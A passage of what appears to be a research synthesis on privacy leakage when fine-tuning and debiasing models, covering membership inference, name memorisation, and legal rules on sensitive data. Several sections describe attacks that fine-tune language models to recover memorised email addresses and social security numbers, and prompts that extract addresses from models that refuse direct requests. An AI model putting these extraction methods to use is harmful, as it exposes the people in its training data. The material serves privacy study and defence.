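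Extra data protects the most exposed records least. Tobaben and colleagues found a β of only 0.27 for the most vulnerable image in one medical dataset. The table applies both values of β to our company's 3,000 biographies, which average 107 per occupation. The advantages in the table's first row are invented, and all of them assume a false-positive rate of 10 per cent.

| Biographies in total | Per occupation | Average advantage (points) | Advantage against the most exposed applicant (points) |
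|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 107 | 20 | 60 |
| 12,000 | 428 | 10 | 41 |
| 48,000 | 1,712 | 5 | 28 |

With sixteen times as much data, the average advantage falls by three-quarters, but the most exposed applicant's falls by only about half.

Tobaben and colleagues also calculated how many examples per category would reduce the measured risk to the limit set by differential privacy. For a classifier with two categories and ε = 1, that limit is a true-positive rate of 27 per cent at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. Their fitted law predicts that the average record would meet it with 160 examples per category. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the average record would need 19,000. The most exposed record would need about 7 million, even at the 10 per cent rate. Our company has fewer than 160 biographies in most occupations. Having more categories also tended to increase the risk,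 though that trend was less clear.

The company can use the law for planning but not to predict its own leakage, because the experiments used images in equal-sized categories. If the law held for rare occupations, an attacker would have about three times as much advantage against the roughly eleven rappers in the dataset as against people in an occupation with 107 biographies.

*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) also found that most of the attacks it compared became less successful as the dataset grew. The exception was an attack in which the attacker has the model's weights and every training record except the one in question. On the medical dataset, this attack became much more successful when the dataset was large. More data may therefore protect an applicant from an outsider but not from someone who already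 has the weights and the other training records.

### Personal details that the task does not need

A model can sort biographies by occupation without outputting the names, employers and home towns they may contain. Szep and colleagues tested whether a model can memorise such details anyway. They trained models to write follow-up plans from hospital discharge summaries, with patients' names appearing only in the input. In the test that supplied the first letter of each name, correct answers rose from 25 to 91 for the Llama model with 1 billion weights but fell from 83 to 48 for the 8-billion-weight model.

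The rise disappears when each name is counted only once, and the larger model's count fell from 41 different names to 29. Across the seven models studied, the number of different names rose in three, all with 3 billion weights or fewer, and fell in the three with 4 billion or more. Without the first letter as a clue, the small Llama recovered only one name before fine-tuning and one after.

These counts suggest few patients' names were easy to extract. Fine-tuning did make the model clearly more confident about the names in the summaries, though part of that increase may come from learning the style of the letters.

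In the small Llama, the number of times a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24 per cent of the variance in how often the model produced it. On the fitted line, 100 more appearances went with only about 5 more extractions. This was the looser count, which accepts any name from the dataset, so it is a noisy measure of memorisation. Context did seem to matter, since names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate was about ten times as high. Szep and colleagues suspect that the text around a detail, and how useful the detail is for the task, matter more than repetition. Our company therefore can't assume that an applicant is safe because her name appears only once.

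Leakage also depends on the type of detail and the language. On the real medical records, fine-tuning sometimes made dates and postcodes harder to extract than from the original model, but names remained a risk. On a synthetic set of financial documents in seven languages, the same models leaked more in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish, typically by 2 to 4 percentage points, so a test in one language is not enough for a company with applicants in several countries.

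### Training the head, an adapter or every weight

The first evidence suggested that freezing most of a model during fine-tuning can increase what it memorises. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a 2022 study of language models by Mireshghallah and colleagues, which measured membership inference and the exposure of planted strings. When the models predicted text equally well, training only the head caused the most memorisation, far more than full fine-tuning or small inserted adapters.

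Wang and Li found the reverse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes on scientific papers published after GPT-2's release, generated 1,000 samples from each model, and compared the samples with the training data using a plagiarism detector. They also varied how many times each paper appeared in the training data. With 20 copies of each paper, more than half the samples from the fully fine-tuned model paraphrased a training text. With LoRA or head-only training, the detector found almost no plagiarism at any model size or level of repetition.

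The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Wang and Li's "head-only" method also trained the last two blocks of the network, unlike the method in the 2022 study. The 2022 study compared models at equal quality, whereas Wang and Li trained with every method for ten passes over the data, after which the fully fine-tuned models performed best. A head trained alone may need many more passes to match their performance, and each pass can add to memorisation. The plagiarism test is a fairly weak attack because it gives the model no true prefix to continue.

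LoRA still leaks less under a stronger attack. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned three models on the same news articles with each method, then measured how many of the training texts their attack could identify at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent:

| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
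|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

The protection weakens as the model grows, and it depends on the data. On a different collection of news texts, the attack identified 46.7 per cent of the members in a Llama-2 model tuned with LoRA. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting, with an inner dimension of 16. Szep and colleagues found that making this dimension eight times as large left the total number of extractions unchanged but increased the number of different names among them.

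Stopping fine-tuning early reduces leakage but does not prevent it. In another test by Ilić and colleagues, with 1,000 members, the attack identified 54.1 per cent of them after one pass of full fine-tuning and 90.2 per cent after three.

Image classifiers do not show the same benefit from training fewer weights. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a network on everyday photos by training its head, a set of adapters or all of its weights. They found no considerable difference between the three methods for the strongest attacks at any of four dataset sizes. They advise teams to choose whichever method performs best on the task.

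The contrast may come from what the model learns to predict. A language model trains on every word of a text, and changing all its weights gives it much room to store the wording. A classifier trains on one label per example, so it has less to store whichever weights change. No study here tested this explanation directly. If it is right, our company's choice of which weights to train matters most when it trains a generative model on the text of the biographies, and LoRA is then the safer option. LoRA would also leave the debiased weights in place. For a classifier with an ordinary head, the company has no good reason to expect LoRA to protect its applicants, and should measure the leakage.

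The weak effect of repetition in the hospital models is also consistent with Wang and Li's experiments, where repetition increased copying only when every weight could change. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the hospital models with a form of LoRA, which does not update every weight.

### Pretraining records in the finished model

Someone who can query only the fine-tuned model may still be able to tell whether a particular example was in the pretraining data. Abascal and colleagues call their method transfer membership inference (TMI). Ordinary attacks rely on the model's confidence in the correct label, but fine-tuning usually replaces the labels, so a classifier might no longer have one for "dugong". Yet fine-tuned classifiers were more confident that a certain dugong photo showed an elephant or a platypus if the photo had been in their pretraining data. Their confidence in "scissors" hardly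 changed. TMI compares the model's probabilities for all the labels with those from reference models pretrained with and without the photo.

In one experiment, Abascal and colleagues pretrained image classifiers on half of a dataset called Tiny ImageNet, then fine-tuned them to recognise the objects in another, Caltech 101. These are the shares of pretraining photos that TMI identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent:

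| Layers trained in fine-tuning | Share of weights trained | Pretraining photos identified |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | Very small | 20.7% |
| Last two layers | 34% | 11.0% |
| Last three layers | 96% | 7.7% |

An attacker with direct access to the pretrained model would have identified 37.2 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore hid much of the evidence but left a good deal of it, even though it changed nearly all the weights.

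Training fewer weights can therefore involve a tradeoff, because it protected the fine-tuning records in language models but preserved more traces of the pretraining records here. For our company, protecting the applicants' records probably matters more, since it collected their data itself and anyone can already query a public pretrained model directly.

Similar tasks also preserve more. Abascal and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which a team estimates the average of a small dataset and borrows information from a larger, related one:

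estimate = α × (average of the large dataset) + (1 − α) × (average of the small one)

The more alike the datasets are, the more weight α the large one should get, and the more the estimate reveals about who is in the large dataset. In their example, the best α was 0.77, and an attack on the large dataset had an AUC of 0.96. When they doubled the distance between the two datasets, the best α fell to 0.51 and the AUC to 0.78. The classifiers behaved similarly. When the new task was to distinguish breeds of cats and dogs, which the pretraining categories did not cover, the team had to retrain every layer, and the attack's AUC was only 0.55.

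TMI also worked on a language model. Abascal and colleagues took Transformer-XL, a public model pretrained on Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuned the last third of its weights on 10,000 examples from a topic-sorting task. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack identified 3.4 per cent of the pretraining passages. When they instead fine-tuned the model on a less similar task, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers, the attack identified 2.6 per cent.

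Abascal and colleagues also measured how much differential privacy during fine-tuning helps. In another image experiment, TMI identified 3.3 per cent of the pretraining photos when ε was 0.5, down from 5.7 per cent without differential privacy. They then put about 1,000 images in both the pretraining and fine-tuning sets and used the same ε. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the guarantee should have limited the attack to 0.16 per cent of these images, but the attack identified 2.5 per cent. An applicant whose biography is in the fine-tuning data and also on a public web page could be exposed in the same way.

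Most people mentioned in a modern language model's pretraining text probably face less risk than these image experiments suggest. The image models were pretrained on small datasets for a hundred or more passes, whereas Hayes and colleagues found that membership attacks were much weaker on language models that saw each text once. The attacker also needs a good idea of what the pretraining data looked like.

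### Forgotten details that later training brings back

A model can stop answering questions about a person but still retain the information. Fine-tuning may then make it answer again, much as it might bring back a bias that debiasing only hid.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *The Janus Interface* with an attack that fine-tunes a model on a few genuine pairs of names and personal details. On GPT-2, the attack recovered up to 35.19 per cent of the targeted email addresses from a collection of emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company, and up to 2.08 per cent of the social security numbers in another dataset. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, it recovered nearly 70 per cent of the email addresses using ten examples.

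Chen and colleagues looked inside GPT-2 to see why this worked. As the model learned other things, its representation of the name–address pairs changed a great deal in the last layer but stayed largely intact in most of the earlier ones. Fine-tuning on a few pairs of the same kind helped restore the last layer's representation, including for people who were not in the fine-tuning data.

Some of the recovered email addresses may be lucky guesses, because many can be guessed from the person's name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) include a control for this in *Sleeping Secrets*. They trained six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3, on name–address pairs from the Enron emails, then on Wikipedia text until the models gave fewer correct addresses. The attack then fine-tuned each model on its own generated answers, with no genuine private records. This increased the share of 100 target addresses the models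 produced, by 6 to 21 percentage points.

The largest gain came from a medium-sized GPT-2. Li and colleagues applied the same trained adapters to a matching model that had never seen the target addresses:

| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Had seen the addresses | 42% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% |

The 13 per cent is roughly what a model can guess from names alone. The same adapters did not raise that figure, so the 21-point gain depended on what the model had seen earlier in its training, not on better guessing in general.

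The attack also worked without naming the targets. When Li and colleagues generated the training examples from invented people, recovery on the same model still rose from 42 to 57.3 per cent. But the examples had to resemble the task of matching a person to an address. When a generic question replaced the person's name, recovery was 41 per cent. The effect also weakened sharply when the addresses were random strings with no link to the name.

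Both studies used fine-tuning designed to recover personal details, so neither shows that ordinary fine-tuning does the same. Sorting biographies by occupation, for example, is very different from matching names to addresses. Fine-tuning a model to look up contact details is much closer to the experiments and might bring back old addresses by accident. The results also matter to anyone who plans to publish a model, because a low extraction rate at release does not measure what a later user could recover by training the model further.

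The attack gained almost nothing when Li and colleagues used an unlearning method called NPO to suppress the target addresses directly, instead of just training the model on other text. Recovery went from 71.0 to 71.3 per cent after moderate unlearning and stayed at 32.0 per cent after stronger unlearning. These results are encouraging about later recovery but not about privacy as a whole, because even before the attack the model gave 71 of the 100 addresses in the moderate case and almost a third in the stronger case.

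### Judging what to share in use

Harmless training data can also make a model careless with information it receives during use. Goel and colleagues wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document, and gave each two equally effective answers. In the "helpful" version, the assistant decides for itself which emails and files are relevant and uses them. In the control version, it asks the user for permission first. Neither version violates privacy, since an assistant in that role is allowed to use the files.

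The researchers fine-tuned six models on each version, five from OpenAI and one from Meta, and tested them on unrelated situations. After fine-tuning on the helpful version, accuracy on PrivacyLens, which tests what an assistant with access to tools discloses, fell by an average of 70.2 per cent relative to the original model, so a score of 90 per cent would drop to about 27. Accuracy on CIMemories, which tests whether an assistant brings up details from earlier conversations, fell by an average of 15 per cent. The control version changed accuracy by less than 1.5 per cent, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause.

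The models were trained to use personal files without asking, and only in office tasks, but they went on to disclose information to strangers. This spread to other settings is more worrying than the loss of restraint itself, which is not very surprising. Goel and colleagues think the models had learned a general rule that being helpful means relaxing the boundaries between contexts.

Real datasets had a smaller effect in the same direction. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, for one pass over 3,000 examples from each of three collections:

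| Fine-tuning data | Relative drop on PrivacyLens |
|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | 24.3% and 20.4% |
| Customer support conversations | 17.1% and 18.9% |
| School mathematics problems | 1.7% |

Privacy scores fell by around 20 per cent in the models trained on emotional and customer support conversations, but ordinary safety tests did not reveal the problem. The models' scores on a test of refusing harmful tasks changed by at most 2 per cent, and their scores on a common-sense test held steady or improved. This comparison did not include the models whose privacy scores fell by 70.2 per cent on average.

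The drop was also larger when Goel and colleagues added irrelevant personal details about the user to the emotional conversations. The same could happen in recruitment, where a team might train an assistant on past exchanges with the applicants' files attached. If our company's model outputs only an occupation, it cannot make this kind of mistake. If the company later trains a model to write to applicants or employers, it should check how the example answers use personal details, even if every answer is appropriate, and include some in which the assistant asks before sharing them.

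### What carries over to a debiased starting model

None of these studies reports starting from a debiased model, so our company can't tell from their figures whether such a model would leak more or less than an ordinary one. How far their results apply to a debiased model depends on the route by which the data leaks.

The findings about fine-tuning records probably carry over best, because Tobaben and colleagues use a simplified classifier to explain the leakage, and their explanation doesn't depend on social bias. The company should expect its applicants' data to be exposed, and unusual applicants to be more exposed than most. The amount of leakage could still differ, because debiasing changes the features that fine-tuning builds on.

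The debiasing method matters for pretraining records. Further training on swapped text might make the model less likely to repeat old personal details, as training on Wikipedia text did for the Enron addresses. Li and colleagues' experiment suggests that such details could still be recoverable.

The least certain case is information given to the model during use. Goel and colleagues found that the features related to privacy are in the late layers and are easier to damage than the features the task relies on. Debiasing methods that edit late layers might also damage the privacy features, but none of these studies tested that.

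The paired test for returning bias can also provide the missing comparison with little extra work. If the company excludes the same random set of people from every run, it can attack each model with the same method and compare the true-positive rates at a low false-positive rate. If it excludes only a few hundred people, it will be able to detect a large difference between the two starting models but not a small one.

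## How debiasing changes privacy leakage

Debiasing can make a model leak more or less about the people in its training data, depending on the method and on whose data an attacker wants. For our company, this effect could arise because the developer of the starting model changed how the model handles private data while debiasing it, or because the company equalises error rates itself during fine-tuning. The experiments on classifiers below mostly resemble the second case, and those on language models the first.

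### Why equal error rates can expose a small group

A model can close the gap between two groups by learning patterns in the smaller group that also hold for new people, or by memorising that group's members in the training data. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) argue that a fairness constraint tends to cause memorisation when a group is small or hard to model, because training enforces the constraint only on the training data.

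Suppose the company's training data include 50 male surgeons and 10 female ones. An ordinary model recognises 45 of the men and 5 of the women. If the company requires equal true-positive rates and the model still recognises 45 men, it has to recognise 9 women. With so few examples, the easiest way to do this may be to rely on details of particular biographies, such as the name of a clinic. Those details help much less with women the model has never seen.

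An attacker could then guess that a surgeon was in the training data whenever the model labels that person correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members,

attack accuracy = ½ × (share of members recognised + share of non-members missed)

and guessing at random gives 50 per cent. These are invented results for the surgeons:

| Group and model | Recognised in training data | Recognised among new people | Attack accuracy |
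|---|---|---|---|
| Men, either model | 90% | 88% | 51% |
| Women, ordinary model | 50% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Women, equalised model | 90% | 55% | 67.5% |

The gap has disappeared on the training data but is still 33 points for new applicants. The women in the training data have also become much easier to identify.

Chang and Shokri found this pattern in neural networks trained on synthetic data. Their 2,500 records came from two groups, and the smallest subgroup, the negative cases in the smaller group, had only about 50 records, half of them for training. The attack used a separate loss threshold for each subgroup, which worked better than a single threshold for everyone. These are the results for the smallest subgroup:

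| Measure | No constraint | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 47.8% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on new records | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Attack accuracy | 60.7% | 68.3% |

In the other three subgroups, attack accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. For one especially exposed record, accuracy rose from 63 to 93 per cent. The thresholds were the best possible for an attacker who already knew the training set, which makes any attack on a small subgroup look stronger than it is. The increase of 7.6 points is therefore more informative than the accuracy before or after it.

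Debiasing increased privacy leakage more when the subgroup was smaller and when the original model was more unfair. The increase also depended on which errors the constraint covered. Equalising only the errors on positive cases left the attack's accuracy at 60.5 per cent, because the exposed records were negative cases. In a separate comparison, adjusting the finished model's predictions instead of its training reduced the attack's accuracy from 63.9 to 55.0 per cent. But this method achieved equality by cutting the model's accuracy on the larger group's negative cases from 85.6 to 48.4 per cent.

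Chang and Shokri trained decision trees on real records of law students, bank customers and criminal defendants, and divided the people into 20 subgroups by outcome and by race, gender or age. Attack accuracy rose in 18 of them. The people who lost the most privacy did not always belong to a demographic minority. Among the law students, the largest rise (from 71.1 to 81.8 per cent) was for those with the negative outcome in the larger racial group, who made up 2.7 per cent of the data. The model's accuracy on new people in that subgroup improved only from 10.8 to 11.8 per cent. Among the bank customers, the largest rise (from 64.5 to 70.7 per cent) was for people under 25 with the positive outcome.

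Some of this increase may have come from the training algorithm rather than fairness itself. The algorithm combines several models, and the combination fitted the training data more closely overall. On the data about defendants, for example, training accuracy rose from 72.4 to 78.7 per cent when the constraint concerned race.

This mechanism could affect our company's applicants if the company reweights their records or otherwise equalises error rates during fine-tuning. If the company fine-tunes a debiased model in the ordinary way, no constraint applies to its biographies, and only the people in the developer's debiasing data are at risk from this mechanism. A company that uses a constraint can compare the gap in error rates between groups on its training data with the gap on held-out people. If the gap has closed only on the training data, the model has probably memorised part of the smaller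 group.

### Fair classifiers that were harder to attack

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, found that fairer models resisted standard membership tests. They trained image classifiers to detect smiles in CelebA photos, with nine times as many photos of one gender as of the other. They made the classifiers fairer with mixup, which trains a model on blends of examples. The disparity in equalised odds fell from 21.7 to 5.6 points, and accuracy rose from 87.6 to 90.5 per cent.

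An attack based on the classifier's scores was right 59.8 per cent of the time on the biased model and 53.2 per cent on the fair one. LiRA, the attack that uses reference models, also found fewer members. Attack accuracy also fell with four other types of fairness method, including reweighting and adversarial training. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the fair models' lower confidence on most of their training photos, which made those photos stand out less from new ones.

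The two findings are compatible if privacy leakage depends on how a model becomes fairer. The smile classifiers improved on new photos, so their fairness did not come mainly from memorisation. In Chang and Shokri's synthetic experiment, most of the small subgroup's improvement was on the training records.

The averages may also hide a loss of privacy. The attack results for the smile classifiers combine both genders, and 90 per cent of the training photos showed the majority. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that fairness methods tended to lower the model's scores for the majority and raise them for the minority. The memorisation argument predicts higher confidence in the minority's training photos. Our company should therefore calculate attack results separately for men and women, pooling occupations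 with too few people.

### What an attacker learns from two versions

The protection disappeared when an attacker could query both the biased and the fair model. Debiasing shifted the scores of training photos in a different way from those of new photos, so the size and direction of the shift are a clue to membership. Tian and colleagues trained an attack on each photo's pair of scores and also adapted LiRA to use both models. These are the results for the smile classifiers:

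| Models the attacker can query | Accuracy of score attack | Members found by LiRA at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model only | 59.8% | 0.6% |
| Fair model only | 53.2% | 0.2% |
| Both | 60.6% | 1.2% |

An attacker with both models was hardly more accurate than one with only the biased model. At the strict threshold, though, the attacker with both found twice as many members as with the biased model alone and six times as many as with the fair one, though still only 12 people in every 1,000. The attack became stronger as the difference in fairness between the two models grew.

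Tian and colleagues (2025) also tried to infer the gender of the person in a photo from the smile classifier's output. The attack was right 56.5 per cent of the time with the biased model's scores, 47.5 per cent with the fair model's and 75.2 per cent with both. With the fair model's internal features alone, it was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for the biased model's, so debiasing had barely removed gender from the features. Anyone who has the photo can usually see the person's gender, so this attack matters more for inputs that conceal it, such as biographies without names and pronouns.

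Developers usually make a debiased checkpoint from a model that is already public, so an attacker can compare the two. What the comparison reveals depends on whose data the attacker wants:

- **People in the pretraining text.** Both versions learned from their data, as in the smile experiment. That experiment used small image classifiers, however, so the size of the effect in a language model is unknown.
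- **People in the debiasing data.** Only the debiased version learned from their data, so the original can serve as a reference model that never saw them. The strong attack by Ilić and colleagues relies on the same kind of comparison.
- **The company's applicants.** The paired test for returning bias requires the company to fine-tune both starting models on the same biographies. If it published both classifiers, an attacker would have a pair much like the one in the smile experiment.

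The company could also create such a pair by accident when it replaces an old classifier with a debiased one, because an outsider may have saved the old scores. Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker could even report a bias to prompt the update. The company should keep its comparison models private and, if recruiters don't need confidence scores, return only the predicted occupation. It can't always delete the old model, because organisations often have to keep earlier versions for audits, as the 2025 study points out. In that case, the company should restrict who can query the old model.

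### Language models after debiasing

In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 32 language models that had been treated for one type of risk (safety, bias or privacy) to see whether the other risks changed. Ten of the models had been treated for bias. The figures here come from a later revision of the paper, first released in October 2025.

Meng and colleagues treated six of the ten themselves, applying two methods to each of three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. One method was BiasUnlearn, and the other was task vectors, which edits a model by adding or subtracting a learned set of weight changes. The developers of other debiasing methods had released the remaining four models. The study measured privacy in three ways, with higher scores meaning greater risk:

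- how far the model's views on sharing personal information differ from people's
- the share of direct requests for private information that it does not refuse
- the share of its answers that are correct when a prompt asks for email addresses from the Enron collection and includes a few real examples

In the six models that the researchers treated, debiasing worsened 14 of the 17 privacy scores they kept for analysis and improved 2. In the four released models, all three scores worsened every time. The table gives the email results for most of the ten models:

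| Original model | Debiasing method | Correct addresses before | Correct addresses after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | BiasUnlearn | 20.0% | 23.0% | +15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BiasUnlearn | 42.9% | 39.0% | −9.25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BiasUnlearn | 52.0% | 63.3% | +21.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Model editing | 55.5% | 67.6% | +21.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning on gender-balanced examples | 20.0% | 26.6% | +33.0% |
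| Mistral 7B | Training on preferred answers | 20.0% | 27.9% | +39.5% |

The debiasing data are unlikely to have taught the models any Enron addresses. The treatments more probably made the models more likely to repeat addresses they had already memorized, or to guess them from people's names. The study did not test a model that had never seen the emails, which Li and colleagues used as a control. The increases are therefore evidence that the models output more correct addresses, but not that they have memorized more.

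Meng and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times, which measures randomness in a model's answers but not how much another debiased copy would differ. Two of the email results also seem less certain than the study suggests. With task vectors, Gemma's leakage rose from 52.0 to 62.1 per cent, which the study counts among the 14 worse scores. The standard deviation over five runs was 25.6 points before debiasing and 4.4 after, so the differences between paired runs must have a standard deviation of at least 21.2 points. With that much variation, the average rise would have to be about 26 points to be significant in a paired test. By the same calculation, the 8-billion-weight Llama's improvement of 4.0 points falls short of the 4.9 or more needed. The individual figures are therefore less certain than the overall direction, which is fairly consistent.

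### Large percentages and small changes

Relative changes can mislead when the original score is close to zero. Before debiasing, the Mistral model in the table refused every direct request for private information. After fine-tuning on gender-balanced examples, it failed to refuse 2.9 per cent of them. Meng and colleagues list this as an increase of more than 200 per cent, replacing the zero in the denominator with a tiny number. In the edited Llama 2 7B, the share of requests it did not refuse rose from 43.1 to 98.2 per cent. That is a relative increase of only 128 per cent, but the rise in percentage points is 19 times Mistral's.

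To limit this problem, the study left a result out of its totals if the original score was at most 0.05 and the change was smaller than 0.05.

### Whether any fine-tuning would do the same

To check whether debiasing caused the changes, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned some of the original models on school mathematics problems instead. They matched the learning rate, the number of steps and the batch size to those of the original treatment. Two of their four comparisons concern the effect of debiasing on privacy, and both measure disagreement with people's views:

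| Model | Change after BiasUnlearn | Change after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +19.6% | −12.5% |

Further training alone does not explain these increases, but training on mathematics may be too mild a comparison. In the experiments by Goel and colleagues, training on mathematics hardly affected contextual privacy, but training on conversations weakened it. A better control would use text about people, similar to the debiasing data but without its corrections. None of the four controls included a test of email leakage, so ordinary fine-tuning might have increased that too.

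The researchers also looked for a cause inside the models by raising and lowering the activity of single units in the network. For some units, this reduced one risk while increasing another. In the smaller Llama, they identified 52 such units for bias and privacy. Debiasing had raised the probability that this model would approve of a privacy violation. Restoring the 52 units to their original activity reversed 30.5 per cent of that increase, while restoring similar units chosen at random reversed none of it.

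Meng and colleagues then repeated the debiasing with the weights of those units frozen. This removed 35 per cent of the increase in the model's privacy score, and 78.5 per cent in the larger Llama, while still meeting the target for bias. In Gemma, privacy ended up better than before any treatment. The technique is of little use to a company that downloads a finished checkpoint, because the developer has to apply it during debiasing. The researchers did not test whether it reduces email leakage.

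### Leaks that direct questions miss

A model can refuse direct requests for private information and still reveal it in response to a more elaborate prompt. Meng and colleagues found this in a Mistral model whose developers had used unlearning to make it safer. The model refused every direct request before and after unlearning, but its rate of correct email addresses in response to more elaborate prompts rose from 33.8 to 54.1 per cent. After a similar treatment, the smallest Llama refused more direct requests but also gave more correct addresses.

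Both models had received safety treatments rather than debiasing, but a developer who tests a debiased checkpoint only with direct questions could miss the same kind of leak. Before using a generative model, our company should run an extraction test on both the original and the debiased version. If the results differ, the company should also check whether the difference survives fine-tuning, which Meng and colleagues did not test.

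### Hiding the make-up of the training data

Debiasing may help with another kind of leak, in which an attacker learns about the training data as a whole. A competitor might want to know what share of the company's applicants are women, for example, without caring who they are. This is called distribution inference. In June 2026, Naidu (2026), in *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, proposed a defence that fine-tunes a model under a fairness constraint and derived a limit on the attacker's advantage:

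advantage ≤ Δ × *W*

Here Δ is the model's disparity in equalised odds, and *W* measures how much the group's share differs between the two datasets the attacker is trying to tell apart. Suppose that, among people with the same true label, a model gives a positive prediction to 30 per cent of men and 22 per cent of women, so Δ is 0.08. If 40 per cent of these people are women, the overall rate is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 22 = 26.8 per cent. If 10 per cent are women, it is 29.2 per cent. The difference of 2.4 points is Δ multiplied by the 0.30 difference in women's share, and it would be zero if the model gave positive predictions to both groups at the same rate.

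The limit is narrow because the proof compares one model's predictions on two populations, whereas the attacker wants to know which population a model was trained on. An attacker with access to the weights might find other evidence of the training population, but Naidu did not test such attacks.

In the experiments, Naidu trained each model on one group, then fine-tuned it on the other with a penalty for unequal error rates. Most of the models also saw some of the first group's data again, so that they wouldn't forget it. The attacker looked for a difference in accuracy between the groups:

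| Dataset and groups | Accuracy gap before (points) | Accuracy gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 14.3 | 2.5 |
| Income, white and non-white people | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| Credit, men and women | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Face photos, white and non-white people | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Biographies, men and women | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Criminal defendants, African-American and Caucasian people | 2.0 | 3.4 |

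The gap shrank in five of the six cases and grew slightly for the criminal defendants. The biographies came from *Bias in Bios*, but the classifier was a small network that used word frequencies, not a language model. Its disparity in equalised odds fell only from 9.1 to 8.3 points, so much of the benefit may have come from adding women's biographies rather than from the fairness penalty.

Hiding a group's share of the data does not protect the individuals in that group. Even if our company's classifier did not reveal how many surgeons were women, its unusually high confidence on one woman's biography could still reveal that she had applied. Naidu also distinguishes these two kinds of leakage and notes that the result does not contradict the increase in membership leakage that Chang and Shokri found. A company concerned about both kinds needs to test for each separately.

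### The sensitive data that debiasing needs

Debiasing can also create a privacy risk outside the model, because it may require collecting and storing people's gender, ethnicity or religion. The developer of the starting model holds the labels used for adversarial training, and the company holds those it uses to measure gaps or reweight its data. Guessing people's ethnicity from their names does not avoid this risk, because the guesses are also information about ethnicity.

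The GDPR has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender is not one of them. Our company still needs a legal basis to record whether an applicant is a woman, but it does not need the additional exception it would need to record her ethnicity.

The EU's AI Act provides such an exception. In the version adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers first had to establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. Systems that filter job applications are on the Act's high-risk list, so a company developing one could already have relied on this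 article, but the developer of a general-purpose debiased model often could not.

A 2026 amendment extended the exception beyond providers of high-risk systems and moved it to a new Article 4a, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law firm's guide. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says the exception now applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) dates its publication to 24 July.

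The European Commission had also proposed lowering the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EDPB and the EDPS recommended in January 2026 keeping the stricter standard, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards, National Law Review reported. According to Lewis Silkin, the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter standard in the final law. Many guides still describe the 2024 version, so a team that wants to use the exception should check the safeguards in the amended text.

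The strict standard favours collecting as few labels as possible. Test-set labels are not used to train the model, but reweighting uses training-set labels to change what the model learns from each person's record. The company should therefore first measure the gap with test-set labels. It should collect training-set labels only if the gap is large enough to justify them and a method that needs no labels, such as deleting telltale wording, has failed to close it.

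## Reducing leakage without adding bias

Some ways of reducing leakage limit how much a model learns from each record, which can harm a small group more than a large one. A company that protects its applicants' data this way may bring back the gap between groups that it hoped to close by starting from a debiased model. The methods that take the least effort, which are applied before any training, can also add bias.

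### Removing details and duplicates

Names do not help a model predict whether someone is a surgeon, so our company can delete them, which also removes a clue to gender. Most teams use a masking tool that finds names, addresses and phone numbers and replaces them with placeholders.

These tools protect some groups better than others. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) put real first names into 32 sentences from customer service conversations and ran three tools on them. Among equally common names, Google's tool missed 51.2 per cent of those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6 per cent of those associated with White people. Amazon's missed 38.2 and 25.3 per cent, and Microsoft's open-source tool showed only a small difference, missing 29.2 and 25.8 per cent. All three did better on the full names of members of the US Congress, so the company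 should check a sample of its own biographies by hand, group by group. It should also look for other identifying details, since a prize and the name of a clinic may be enough to identify a surgeon.

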